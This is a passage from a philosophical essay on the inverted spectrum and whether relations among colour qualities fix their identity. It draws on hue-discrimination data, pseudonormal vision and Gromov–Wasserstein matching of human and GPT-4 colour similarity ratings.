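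Counted in hue steps, the path from yellow to blue on the Munsell circle covers three fifths of the circle through red and two fifths through green. The red–green and complete reversals fail because they would swap these unequal paths. The blue–yellow reversal keeps each path in place, so the unequal lengths do not count against it. It would fail if red had to stay unchanged, because red is one fifth of the circle from yellow and two fifths from blue. But if red can change, the reversal can exchange red with purple and preserve all these distances. Ruling it out then depends on more detailed comparisons of lightness and on the differences between yellow and blue, some of which may come from daylight rather than from the qualities themselves.

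## Near-symmetries and differences between people

Most asymmetries in human colour space are matters of degree. For example, people can tell apart more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green, so Invert's hue counts should differ from Nonvert's. But the counts contain errors, and they also vary among people with ordinary colour vision. If an inversion changes someone's counts by less than these errors and differences, experimenters will miss it, even though the space is rigid.

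### The error of a mapping

The error of a mapping is the largest amount by which it changes the distance between any two qualities. If *d*(*x*, *y*) is the distance between qualities *x* and *y*, and *f* is the mapping, the error is the largest value of |*d*(*x*, *y*) − *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*))| over all pairs. An automorphism has an error of zero, and a near-automorphism has an error below some stated limit.

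Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nonvert can distinguish 20 steps of hue between red and yellow, 16 between yellow and green, 18 between green and blue, and 26 between blue and red. The distance between two hues is the number of steps the shorter way round the circle, so red is 36 steps from green. Exchanging red and green maps the 20 steps from red to yellow onto the 16 from green to yellow, a mismatch of 4, and the 26 steps from blue to red onto the 18 from blue to green, a mismatch of 8. The distances from red to green and from yellow to blue stay the same, so the error, which is the largest mismatch, is 8.

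| Exchange | Worst mismatch | Error | Does lightness allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ↔ green | 26 steps against 18 | 8 | Yes |
| Yellow ↔ blue | 26 against 20 | 6 | If black and white also change places |
| Half turn | 26 against 16 | 10 | If black and white also change places |
| Quarter turn, either way | 26 against 18 | 8 | No |
| Red ↔ yellow, green ↔ blue | 26 against 16 | 10 | No |
| Red ↔ blue, green ↔ yellow | 20 against 18 | 2 | No |

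The last exchange is almost a perfect symmetry of this hue circle, but anyone who compared the lightness of vivid colours would detect it at once. A small error therefore means little unless it is measured across all the relations that make up the colour space.

Near-symmetries also combine differently from exact ones. Doing the red–green and yellow–blue exchanges in sequence produces the half turn. If experimenters can detect only errors above 8, they will miss each exchange but detect the half turn, because the errors from the two exchanges can add up. With exact symmetries, however, ruling out one of the three reversals always rules out at least one of the others.

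If Invert has Nonvert's qualities with red and green exchanged, she will distinguish 16 steps between red and yellow things, 20 between yellow and green, 26 between green and blue, and 18 between blue and red. She would stand out if everyone else's counts were within 3 steps of Nonvert's, but none of her four counts would look unusual if other people's differed from Nonvert's by up to 10 steps in either direction.

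Invert's counts are more informative together than separately. Suppose that Nonvert's counts are the average and that each count varies independently between people, with a standard deviation of 5 steps. About one ordinary person in six would then differ from the average overall by at least as much as Invert does. A test for her pattern would do better, but with its threshold halfway between her pattern and Nonvert's, it would still misclassify about one ordinary person in ten as inverted. If inverted people were rare, nearly everyone it classified as inverted would be ordinary. Further trials would measure each person's counts more accurately but would not reduce the variation between people.

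### How much people vary

In the best-known measurement of this variation, in 1968, Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people to find unique green among lights of a single wavelength. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This is a clearly visible difference, since a light only 15 nanometres from a person's unique green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. All 50 people would pass as normal on standard tests of colour vision. Some of the variation comes from differences in the eye's lens and receptor pigments.

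Koenderink, van Doorn and Braun (2024), in *The well-tempered color circle*, measured how precisely 30 people could reproduce hues from around the colour circle. Each person looked at a coloured patch on a busy background and then adjusted a second patch to match it. The first patch disappeared during each adjustment, so people had to rely on very short-term memory. The size of each person's errors at 48 hues gave a profile of how their precision varied around the circle.

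The correlation between two people's profiles ranged from −0.11 to 0.92, with a median of 0.64. Since some pairs of ordinary observers had almost uncorrelated profiles, a poor match between two profiles is not evidence of an inversion. Each person's profile agreed better with the group's median profile, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.91. People could reliably distinguish between 34 and 95 hues by this method, with a median of 58. Koenderink and colleagues attribute some of the variation to how much error people were willing to tolerate, but a single observer's pattern changed little when they repeated the measurements.

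These differences are large compared with those in the invented example. If one person distinguishes 34 hues and another 95, and their hues are matched red to red and green to green, at least one of the four stretches must differ by at least 15 steps. Comparing each stretch's share of the circle would remove the difference in totals, but not the differences in pattern.

The variation still followed a pattern. Everyone was least precise near red, green and blue, and for 19 of the 30 people the errors were largest near green, then blue, then red. Swapping red and green would change that order to red, blue, green, the only one of the six possible orders that nobody showed. Thirty people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The order of errors would also expose Invert only if the unevenness depended on the qualities rather than on the lights or the display.

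### Shifted spectra

Ned Block uses this variation to avoid the dispute over whether a full inversion is possible. *Jack and Jill have shifted spectra* (Block 1999) argues that people of different genders, races and ages probably have colour experiences that are shifted relative to one another. Suppose five patches run from yellowish green to bluish green. The third patch might give Smith the quality that the fourth gives Jones, and the fourth might give Smith the quality that the fifth gives Jones.

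*Intentionalism, spectrum shifts, and the puzzle of true blue* (Speaks 2009) lists two pieces of evidence for Block's claim. First, the ranges people choose for unique green and unique blue overlap, so a light that looks purely green to one person can look purely blue to another. Second, men and women make different matches on the anomaloscope, an instrument on which people mix red and green light until the mixture matches an orange or yellow light.

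The anomaloscope results are harder to explain as differences in how people use words. If a mixture matches the yellow light for Jill but not for Jack, then Jack has two different qualities where Jill has only one. At least one of the two lights must therefore give Jack a different quality from Jill's, unless qualities cannot be compared across people at all. The test does not show which light does so.

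Block argues against representationalism. If Jack and Jill experience different qualities when they look at the same green chip, a representationalist must say that the chip appears to them to have different colours. It cannot be exactly both shades, so apparently at least one of them sees it incorrectly. But both have normal vision, and it seems arbitrary to say that men see the chip's true colour and women do not. A red–green inversion would raise the same problem, but shifts actually occur.

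Shifts are less useful against structural individuation. They are detectable, since Smith and Jones pick different patches when asked which is pure green. A shift might also leave all the relations among a person's qualities intact and change only which stimuli produce them. Clark's definitions mention no stimuli, so he can then say that Smith and Jones have the same pure green quality but get it from different patches.

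The stimulus-tied account has trouble with shifts, as it did with Otto and Sally's chip. It assigns the same quality to Smith's and Jones's experiences of the fourth patch, even if the patch looks pure green to Smith and slightly yellowish to Jones. Tying qualities to stimuli blocks a full red–green inversion, but it also gives an implausible answer in these smaller, actual cases.

### Exchanged cone pigments

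Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal Vision*, argues that some people may really have red and green exchanged. The eye has three types of cone, which she calls R-, G- and B-cones, and each normally contains its own light-sensitive pigment. In the simple model of colour vision that she uses, the brain receives two colour signals, calculated from the average stimulation *r*, *g* and *b* of the three types:

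- red–green signal: *r* − *g*
- yellow–blue signal: *g* + *r* − *b*

A positive red–green signal produces a reddish experience, and a negative one produces a greenish experience. A positive yellow–blue signal produces a yellowish experience, and a negative one produces a bluish experience. When either signal is zero, neither colour of its pair appears.

Some red–green blind people have the G-cone pigment in both their R-cones and their G-cones, while others have the R-cone pigment in both. Either way, *r* always equals *g*, so the red–green signal is always zero. According to the genetic theory Nida-Rümelin relies on, different genes cause the two conditions, and one man can inherit both. His R-cones would then contain the G-cone pigment and his G-cones the R-cone pigment. In 1974 the geneticist Thomas Piantanida estimated that this happens in about 14 of every 10,000 males.

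Suppose light from a ripe orange gives most people *r* = 8, *g* = 3 and *b* = 1. Their red–green signal is 5 and their yellow–blue signal is 10, so the orange looks yellow with some red in it. A man with exchanged pigments has *r* = 3 and *g* = 8. His yellow–blue signal is still 10, but his red–green signal is −5, so the orange should look yellow with some green in it. He can distinguish the same lights as other people and has learned to call this colour "orange". The vision scientist Robert Boynton called such people "pseudonormal" and thought that their reversed sensations would be "difficult, if not impossible, to prove".

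Nobody had identified such a person when Ross (1999) replied to Nida-Rümelin in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*. Ordinary colour vision tests would probably not find one, because they test whether people can tell colours apart. Nida-Rümelin thinks subtler psychological experiments might find one if red and green sensations have different innate effects, for example on emotion, that learning does not override. Otherwise, one would have to examine the retina.

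Her prediction also depends on how the visual system develops. She treats R-cones and G-cones as distinguishable by their form, whatever pigment they contain, and assumes that exchanging the pigments does not alter their connections to the red–green signal. But if the developing nervous system connected cones according to how they respond to light, it would connect the exchanged cones the other way round, and the man would see tomatoes as other people do. If the two types differed only in their pigments, no cone could contain the wrong pigment. The genetics from the 1970s does not settle these questions.

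Nida-Rümelin considers a similar objection, that one could define an R-cone as any cone with the R-cone pigment. She answers that if someone's pigments were exchanged in adulthood, colour science predicts that the person would notice and report a drastic change, whereas the new definition implies that nothing has changed. This is a good reply to the redefinition, but it leaves the question about development open, because an adult's connections are already in place when the pigments change, while those of someone born with the exchange could adapt to it as they form.

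Ross accepts that pigments could be exchanged but denies that this would also exchange colour experiences. He objects that Nida-Rümelin assumes the state of the nervous system determines which colour a person experiences. Some philosophers instead hold that the colour experienced depends on how that state is related to the objects seen. On their view, a positive signal can underlie an experience of red in most people, while a negative signal can do so in a man with exchanged pigments. Nida-Rümelin finds this mysterious, since the brain has no access to the light that caused the signal. Ross thinks this reply assumes that only what happens in the brain matters.

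She also argues that philosophers should not dismiss as incoherent or false a hypothesis that colour scientists take seriously. In a further reply, Ross says it is crucial to her argument that the scientists themselves describe the case as an inversion. He has a point, because colour science could establish that the signals are reversed, but concluding that the sensations are reversed also requires a view about what fixes sensations. Still, the case is a problem for anyone who claims to know from the meaning of "looks red" alone that no such man could exist.

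If relations individuate qualities, whether the man is inverted depends on where the asymmetries between red and green arise. If they arise from the pigments, they stay with the stimuli. He will distinguish 20 steps between red and yellow things, just as Nonvert does, and the quality he gets from tomatoes will have all the relations of Nonvert's red. A structuralist will call it red, whatever the sign of the signal. If the asymmetries arise later, in how the brain handles positive and negative signals, he will distinguish only 16 steps there, and his tomato quality will have the relations of Nonvert's green. A structuralist can then agree that he is inverted, and careful experiments could in principle reveal the inversion. In neither case do different qualities have the same relations, unless one already believes that the signal fixes the quality independently of its relations.

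### Sharing a quality approximately

Variation between people makes an inverted person harder to detect, which helps defenders of inversion. It also creates a separate problem for structuralists. If relations fix qualities exactly, and no two people have exactly the same relations among their qualities, then no two people have exactly the same quality.

Rosenthal accepts this, because he constructs each quality space for one person at one time. Experimenters can average just noticeable differences over many people, but he says any objective method must reflect how individuals vary. He also accepts that qualities have slightly blurred boundaries and sometimes overlap, because experimenters can establish discrimination only statistically.

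Even so, "tomatoes look the same to both of us" might be true in a loose sense, just as two people can be the same height for every practical purpose without matching to the nearest micrometre. On Rosenthal's local account, a difference among the blues need not affect the reds, though on the holism of Fink and colleagues it changes every quality at least a little.

A structuralist who relies on approximate sameness must hold that small differences in relations produce only small differences in quality. Near-symmetries are a problem for that principle. In the invented example, red is 20 steps from yellow and 26 from blue, while green is 16 from yellow and 18 from blue. Their distances from yellow and blue differ by at most 8 steps, yet red and green are 36 steps apart. Similar relations therefore do not guarantee similar qualities, even within one person's rigid space. The structuralist can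 add relations, such as those to pink or to warmth, but each one must separate red from green by more than it separates one person's red from another's.

Suppose Otto distinguishes 18 steps from red to yellow, 18 from yellow to green, 22 from green to blue and 22 from blue to red. None of his counts differs from Nonvert's by more than 4, so he would pass as ordinary. Matching his red to Nonvert's red and his green to Nonvert's green gives an error of 6, because his yellow and blue are 40 steps apart and Nonvert's are 34. Matching his red to Nonvert's green and his green to Nonvert's red gives the same error, because swapping red and green leaves Otto's step counts unchanged. Clark compared identifying a quality to finding the femur in a leg, which works because no other bone comes close to fitting the description, but Otto's red and green fit the description of Nonvert's red equally well.

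Tying qualities to stimuli would settle which quality is which, since tomatoes produce both Otto's red and Nonvert's. Rosenthal can therefore allow people to vary and still identify each quality. Clark has to hope that the full colour space, including lightness and saturation, contains asymmetries larger than the differences between people.

### What inverted people would believe

In *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*, Sundström (2002) thinks asymmetries are not the main difficulty for defenders of inversion. His argument would apply even if colour space were perfectly symmetrical. He imagines two speakers of the same language who are disposed to use colour words in exactly the same way and perform alike in sorting tests.

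Their agreement extends to how things look. Sundström contrasts them with Carl, whose experiences change after brain surgery. Carl works out that things which now look green to him are really red, so he calls tomatoes "red" like everyone else. But he still says that they look green. Sundström's two speakers both say that tomatoes look red. He then argues from four premises:

1. When the two speakers say that something "looks red", they say the same thing about it.
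2. What each of them says is what each believes.
3. Their colour experiences are nevertheless inverted.
4. What it is like to see a thing's colour can differ between them only if the thing appears to them to have different colours.

The third and fourth premises imply that a tomato appears to have different colours to the two speakers, while the first two imply that both believe it looks red. At least one of them must therefore be wrong about how the tomato, and nearly everything else he sees, looks to him, however carefully he attends to it. Sundström finds this unacceptable and concludes that such speakers could not be inverted.

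Defenders of inversion are most likely to reject the first premise. Chalmers sometimes suggests that "red experience" works like "here", so that each speaker uses it for his own quality. Sundström replies that people do not treat such words that way. If two people say "I saw grass here", nobody can conclude without further information that they saw it in the same place. If both say "grass looks green to me", people readily conclude that it looks green to both. This is good evidence about how people use the words, but they may be assuming that others' experiences are like their own, which is the point in dispute.

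Shoemaker rejects the fourth premise instead. On his view, tomatoes look red to both speakers, but each sees this by seeing a different "appearance property". Sundström doubts that people see any such properties. Suppose that after his surgery Carl gradually adjusts until he no longer says or thinks that tomatoes look green. Shoemaker would have to say that the surgery changed both the colours that objects appeared to have and their appearance properties, and that only the apparent colours returned to normal. But Carl would have noticed only one change after the surgery.

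If tomatoes look green to a man with exchanged pigments, but he says they "look red" and means what others mean by it, he has been wrong about his own experience all his life. Nida-Rümelin holds instead that other people are mistaken in believing that his experiences are like theirs. That is more plausible than supposing he cannot tell how tomatoes look to him, but it requires her to reject one of Sundström's other premises.

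Sundström admits in a footnote that the perfect agreement he assumes is empirically extraordinary, given how much people differ over unique hues and colour matches. He counts any systematic difference in colour experience as an inversion, so his argument strictly allows that many actual pairs of people, perhaps all, are inverted. He is confident that he could adjust the argument but does not say how. One way would be to compare the size of the supposed difference in experience with the size of the difference in what people say. When Smith calls a patch pure green and Jones calls it slightly yellowish, their words reflect the whole difference, and neither need be mistaken about how it looks. But if tomatoes looked green to Invert and she differed from her neighbours only by a few steps in a discrimination test, her words would reflect almost none of the difference, and Sundström could still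 object that she was wrong about nearly everything she saw.

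## Matching two colour structures without labels

Four hues can be paired with another person's four in only 24 ways, so a person can check by hand how much each pairing distorts the distances between hues. For 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ pairings. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used an algorithm to search among them. The algorithm receives two tables of dissimilarities, one from each group of people, without colour labels. If it pairs red with red, the relations in the tables are enough to identify red, as Clark's way of defining colours requires.

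### How the algorithm works

The method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, treats matching as a problem of moving sand. Each of the *n* colours in the first table has a pile of size 1/*n*, and each colour in the second has room for the same amount. A transport plan, Γ, lists how much sand goes where, so Γᵢₖ is the amount that goes from colour *i* in the first table to colour *k* in the second. Let *D*ᵢⱼ be the dissimilarity between colours *i* and *j* in the first table, and *D*′ₖₗ the dissimilarity between colours *k* and *l* in the second. The best plan is the one that minimises

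Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. In words, take two colours from the first table and the two they go to in the second, and square the difference between the two distances. The sum is the average of these squares, weighted by how much sand travels each way. Its smallest possible value is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is zero when some pairing preserves every distance.

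Nonvert's invented hue circle from the previous section has 20, 16, 18 and 26 steps between neighbouring hues. If the second table is an exact copy of his, pairing each hue with itself gives a sum of 0. Exchanging red and green changes four of the six distances, by 4, 4, 8 and 8 steps. The squares of these changes add up to 160, each distance appears twice in the table, and the table has 16 entries, so the sum is 320/16, or 20. Exchanging yellow and blue gives 10. Exchanging red with blue and green with yellow gives only 2, so a little noise in the second table could give that pairing a lower sum than the correct one.

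In a perfectly symmetrical space, matching can fail even without noise. If the four hues sit at the corners of a square, all eight automorphisms give a sum of 0. The algorithm cannot mix them, because sending half of red to red and half to green would treat two distant hues as if they were in the same place, which raises the sum. It will end at one of the eight, depending on where it starts. The identity matches all four hues correctly, the two diagonal reflections match two each, and the other five match none. That is eight correct matches over eight automorphisms, an average of one hue in four, which is no better than guessing. By Burnside's lemma, the average number of correct matches over all automorphisms always equals the number of orbits.

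A low matching rate can therefore mean that two structures differ, or that they are the same and symmetrical. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance helps to tell these apart, since it is near zero in the second case. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, a 2026 paper on symmetry in experience, proposes using the method to test whether people's neural representations of attributes such as hue share a common shape. A small distance would be good evidence that they do, but it would not establish which hue corresponds to which, because two perfect circles fit each other at any rotation.

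The search can also get stuck at a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves even though a very different plan is better. Kawakita and colleagues ran the search 200 times for each comparison, starting from random plans. They added a term to the sum that favours spreading the sand out, which helps the search find good plans. They then kept the plan whose sum was lowest without that term.

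### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita and colleagues recruited 488 people from the general population online, along with 548 who described themselves as colour-blind. They excluded people who failed attention checks or rated repeated pairs inconsistently. They also showed the second group plates with hidden numbers, and excluded anyone who seemed to be faking or who could read most of the numbers that red–green colour blindness should hide. This left 426 colour-typical people and 257 colour-atypical people, most of whom probably had some form of red–green deficiency.

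On each trial, two coloured discs appeared on a grey background for a quarter of a second, and the person rated how different they looked on an eight-point scale. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162. The researchers therefore pooled 75 ratings from each of 128 people, which gave 9,600 ratings, or about two per pair. To reduce the noise and fill the gaps, they placed the colours in a 20-dimensional space so that the distances fitted the ratings as closely as possible, and used those distances as the group's table. They then matched this table with that of another group of 128 people, with no members in common, and repeated the procedure with 20 random pairs of groups.

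A colour counts as matched if the plan sends more of it to the same colour in the other structure than to any other colour. Under a looser criterion, the same colour only has to be among the three or five colours that receive the most.

| Groups compared | First choice | In the first three | In the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% |
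| Typical with atypical | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Among colour-typical people, relations usually narrow a colour down to about five of the 93, but they identify the exact shade only half the time. Some of the misses are presumably noise, because each pair had only two ratings. At this resolution, each colour's relational position is close to unique.

This result counts against the three reversals that passed Palmer's test with a few landmark colours. If all three fitted these ratings as well as the correct pairing does, the algorithm would have had four equally good plans and should have picked a reversal about three times in four. The average of 94 per cent is too high for that. Even if half the colours still had their correct match among the first five choices under a reversal, at most two of the 20 comparisons could have ended in one. A near-symmetry should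 also appear among the failed runs, as a plan with a low sum and few correct matches. But in the comparison that Kawakita and colleagues present in detail, plans with low sums tended to have many correct matches.

### Typical and colour-blind viewers

When the researchers paired a colour-typical group with a colour-atypical one, the algorithm did little better than chance. Symmetry is an unlikely explanation, since each population could be matched with itself, and the Gromov–Wasserstein distance was consistently higher between the two populations than within either. The pairing probably failed because reds and greens lie close together in the atypical structure but far apart in the typical one.

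An earlier analysis of the same ratings makes the failure look more surprising. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) averaged the ratings across each population instead of drawing random groups. The two resulting tables correlated at 0.57, yet the algorithm matched only seven of the 93 colours.

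A correlation compares red with red and green with green, so it doesn't test whether some other pairing would fit better. Suppose Nonvert's hue circle has the distances given above, and someone else's has the same distances but with red and blue swapped, and green and yellow swapped. The hue-by-hue correlation between their tables is 0.98, but the algorithm would pair every hue with the wrong one, because that pairing preserves all the distances exactly. So a high correlation, even one much higher than 0.57, is weak evidence against an inversion.

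The failure affects blues as well as reds and greens, but I would not take this as evidence for Fink and colleagues' holism over Rosenthal's local account if the question is whether blue itself has changed. The algorithm scores each pairing by all the distances at once, so squeezing the reds and greens together can give a very different pairing the best overall score. That can change how the blues are matched even if neighbouring blues are just as far apart as before.

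In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, Allen objects to the whole approach on the holistic ground that someone who sees red differently also sees every other colour differently. Kawakita and colleagues come close to accepting this. They treat a structural match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences, and conjecture that people whose structures do not match exactly must have different experiences. Taken strictly, that conjecture would imply that the colour-typical groups also have different experiences from one another, so it too needs some standard of approximate sameness.

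### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The 2024 paper also matched people's colour judgements with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models that are now several generations old. The researchers gave each model the computer codes for two colours, asked how different people would find them on a scale from 0 to 7, and averaged five complete sets of answers. For comparison, they computed distances in two standard colour spaces. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light, and LAB is designed to approximate perceived differences.

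| Compared with colour-typical people | Correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-atypical people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB correlates with human ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does, but the algorithm matched only four of LAB's colours, compared with 85 of GPT-4's. GPT-4 was therefore not just computing distances in one of these two models. A version given coloured patches instead of codes did slightly worse than the text version.

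Wherever GPT-4's answers came from, the result is evidence against symmetry in the human table, because the algorithm could hardly have matched 85 colours correctly if many places in that table had been interchangeable. A single comparison might have landed on the right one of four equally good pairings by luck, but the 20 comparisons between human groups make that explanation implausible. The matching rate with GPT-4 is higher than the 51 per cent between those groups, probably because the human table was less noisy. It drew on all 426 people, so about 16 of them had rated each pair.

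The match is much weaker evidence about GPT-4 itself. The model learned from text written largely by people who see colours, and Kawakita and colleagues note that its training data probably came from the same language and culture as their participants. Neither they nor Allen infer that a language model has colour experiences. A system with no sensory qualities, or with qualities unlike any human's, could produce the same table.

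### Children

Adults have sorted things by colour name for decades, so some of the structure in their ratings might come from language. Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues tested Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults in *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children* (2025). Participants rated pairs drawn from nine colours on a four-point scale from "very similar" to "very dissimilar", using an interface that needed little language. About half of the 3-year-olds finished the task on a touch panel and gave reliable answers.

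The ratings were similar at all ages and in both countries. In Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Moriguchi says this surprised the team because children's use of colour names changes greatly over these years. This similarity makes it less likely that naming creates the main relations between colours, although even 3-year-olds know some colour words.

Moriguchi and colleagues also reported that ratings of some pairs changed slightly with age. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, reproduced those changes without assuming any difference in how colours look. They simulated each child by replacing some of an adult's ratings with random answers (20 per cent for 3-year-olds, falling to 5 per cent for 12-year-olds) and adding noise that shrank with age. On a four-point scale, noise can move a rating of 1 only upwards, so careless answers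 shift the average rating as well as increasing the spread. PNAS, which published the study, also printed a reply titled "Children's color qualia structure is similar to adults'".

The simulation removes a supposed difference between children and adults, but not the similarity between them. That similarity was measured by correlating each participant's ratings with the adult average, colour by colour, which assumes that a child's red corresponds to an adult's red. Matching the children's tables without labels would be a better test of inversion. Nine colours allow only 362,880 pairings, so a computer could check them all and avoid local optima. But with nine colours and four possible answers, several pairings might be almost tied.

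### From matched patches to matched qualities

When the algorithm pairs red with red, it pairs a patch seen by one group with the same patch seen by another. Like the earlier tests, it would detect a woman's red–green reversal only if the asymmetries belong to the qualities rather than the eye, in which case it should pair her reds with other people's greens. Bosten and Franklin point out that models of basic colour signals early in the visual system can account well for similarity ratings, and they conclude that such ratings cannot isolate processes specific to qualia.

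The choice of colours can also make positions look more distinctive than they are. A perfectly circular hue space has infinitely many symmetries, but suppose people are tested on just three hues, at 0, 50 and 150 degrees. The distances between them are 50, 100 and 150 degrees, all different, so only one pairing preserves them. Someone whose hues had all turned by 90 degrees would produce the same three distances, and the algorithm would match all her patches correctly because the sample is asymmetric, even though the circle is not. With 93 colours the gaps are smaller, and a reversal would take most patches close to some other patch, but an uneven selection could still give the correct pairing an advantage. A fairer test would include, for every colour, the colour that each reversal sends it to, and would compare the sums for the three reversals with the sum for the correct pairing.

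Group averages can hide individual differences. Exchanged cone pigments are so rare, on Piantanida's estimate, that even an all-male group of 128 would usually include nobody who has them, and one or two such men would barely affect the average. The group results do count against very widespread inversion if the asymmetries belong to the qualities themselves. In that case, if half of each group had the red–green reversal, the two halves would cancel out, the average table would be symmetrical between red and green, and the algorithm could not have distinguished them so consistently. But if the asymmetries came from the eye, half the population could be inverted and the results would be the same.

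Similarity ratings are only one measure of the relations between colours. Rosenthal distrusts them and would want a table of just noticeable differences, which Kawakita and colleagues agree might capture finer detail. Putting appearances into words may also lose detail. In *The similarity structures between visual judgment and verbal description*, Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024) used the same algorithm to compare the similarity structure of people's visual judgements with that of their verbal descriptions. The two structures matched in broad categories but not item by item.

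In a talk on this research, Tsuchiya (2025) gives a mathematical reason for expecting relations to fix sensory qualities. The Yoneda lemma, a result in category theory (which studies objects through the mappings between them), implies that two objects with the same relations to everything are the same, at least up to isomorphism. In terms of distances, if every colour is as far from red as it is from green, this holds for red too. Red is at zero distance from itself, so it is also at zero distance from green. An inversion, however, requires only a rearrangement of the colours that turns red's distances into green's. Like weak discernibility, the lemma establishes that red and green are different hues but does not identify which one is red.

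Comparing individuals would require far more data. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that each participant would have to make more than 4,000 ratings, nearly one for every pair of the 93 colours. In the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025), Oizumi says that without such comparisons the team "could not say anything about individual differences", and in October 2025 Tsuchiya still listed a study of individuals as ongoing and future work. Finding out whether real people resemble Otto, whose red fits Nonvert's red and green equally well, would require a separate table of ratings for each person.

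## Minds whose quality spaces are symmetrical

Structural individuation is a claim about qualities in general, so it should hold for any possible creature that has them. A defender of inversion can therefore concede every asymmetry that vision scientists have found in people and look for another possible mind in which two qualities could change places.

A structuralist could claim that relations fix qualities in humans and say nothing about other minds. But if something besides relations makes one quality differ from another in a creature with a symmetrical quality space, human qualities presumably have it too. It is hard to see why it would stop mattering in us just because our colour space is asymmetrical.

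### A world of greys

In 1975 Sydney Shoemaker proposed a perceiver who sees only black, white and shades of grey. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he points out that we know quite well what this would be like, because we often see the world this way in photographs and films. Some people do see this way, including the vision scientist Knut Nordby, who wrote a short autobiography about seeing no hues. His eyes worked only with rods, the receptors for dim light.

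Suppose this perceiver can distinguish nine greys, numbered from 1 for black to 9 for white. Mapping each grey *k* to 10 − *k* swaps black and white, moves 3 to 7, and leaves the middle grey where it is. Any two greys remain the same number of steps apart. Someone born with this swap would see snow as black but call it "white", and would agree with everyone else about which two of any three greys look most alike.

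The mapping preserves distances but not the relation "lighter than". Grey 7 is lighter than grey 3, and the exchange reverses their order. If "lighter than" counts as one of the relations, the line of greys is rigid for the same reason that the natural numbers are. However, a Ramsey sentence like Clark's could keep this relation only by naming it. If a variable replaces "lighter than" as well, the sentence means only that some relation puts the greys in a line, and "darker than" does that equally well. A structuralist has to appeal to something other than the greys to say what is special about the lighter direction.

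Justin Broackes argues in a 2007 paper, whose abstract appears in Simon Fraser University's *The Inverted Spectrum*, that black and white cannot be reversed because they have different connections with illumination, shadow and visibility. When the lights go down, for example, things darken and their details disappear. For someone whose black and white were exchanged, details would disappear as things turned white. A structuralist can then say that whatever quality goes with this loss of detail is black. If Broackes is right, the blue–yellow and complete reversals of human colour also fail, since both exchange black with white, but the red–green reversal is unaffected.

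### Creatures with a more regular colour space

Block imagines creatures who see roughly as we do but whose colour space lacks the irregularities of ours. He thinks the facts about human colour space matter to functionalism "only in a subtle and indirect way". If there could be creatures with visual experience to whom those facts did not apply, functionalism would be false even if no human spectrum could be inverted. He adds that genetic engineers might be able to make people as willing to have a name for light green as for light red. Making their colour space symmetrical would require much more, such as evening out the number of hues on each side of yellow.

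C. L. Hardin doubts that creatures with symmetrical quality spaces would have colours as we know them. He sees no reason to call a quality "red" if it lacks red's warmth, its pale version pink and the many purples between it and blue. Structuralists have to agree, since on their view a quality with different relations is a different quality. But this only affects what we should call the creatures' qualities. According to notes from the University of Notre Dame, undetectable inversion in any sensory modality with a symmetrical space would raise the same problems, whether or not it counted as *spectrum* inversion.

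According to Ross, Hardin seems to regard talk of mere possibilities in general as ignorant speculation. Ross thinks this is too dismissive, because considering possibilities is how people make progress on questions that science cannot yet handle. Still, showing that a mind could have symmetrically arranged qualities is much harder than writing down a symmetrical table of distances.

### Must every quality space be asymmetrical?

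Kalderon and Hilbert (2000), in *Color and the Inverted Spectrum*, argue that every possible version of the inverted spectrum argument is unsound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also hold that "every possible quality space must be asymmetrical". If so, neither Shoemaker's perceiver nor Block's creatures could exist. They think that similarity relations individuate colours, and that the similarities an experience represents determine what the experience is like. The claim about asymmetry would follow from that view like this:

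1. A colour's similarities to other colours make it the colour it is.
2. Suppose that some quality space has a symmetry that exchanges two colours, A and B.
3. A's pattern of similarities then matches B's.
4. By premise 1, A and B are the same colour, so the symmetry does not exchange two colours after all.
5. No quality space therefore has such a symmetry.

Step 4 works only if colours with matching patterns must be identical. On a weaker reading of premise 1, two colours need only be weakly discernible, as A and B are, so symmetrical spaces are possible. The stronger reading rules them out, but it is the principle that the example of the symmetrical creature was supposed to test. Anyone who thinks such a creature is possible will take that as a reason to reject the stronger reading of the premise.

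The conclusion is also implausible in simple cases. An animal might have only two visual qualities, one produced by light and one by darkness. If distance is the only relation between them, the space is symmetrical, because exchanging the two leaves that distance unchanged. Kalderon and Hilbert would have to say that no such animal is possible or find another relation that distinguishes the qualities. In a real animal, the two qualities would probably be related differently to behaviour. For example, the animal might swim towards the light. But premise 1 mentions only similarities between colours.

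Their wider theory does not independently support the asymmetry. Kalderon (2007), in *The Multiply Qualitative*, explains that objects have indefinitely many properties, and that the visual system selects which of them a perceiver can see. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher H. H. Price: where I put my hand determines which bun I pick up, but my hand does not create the bun. This account allows a visual system to select a symmetrical family of colours.

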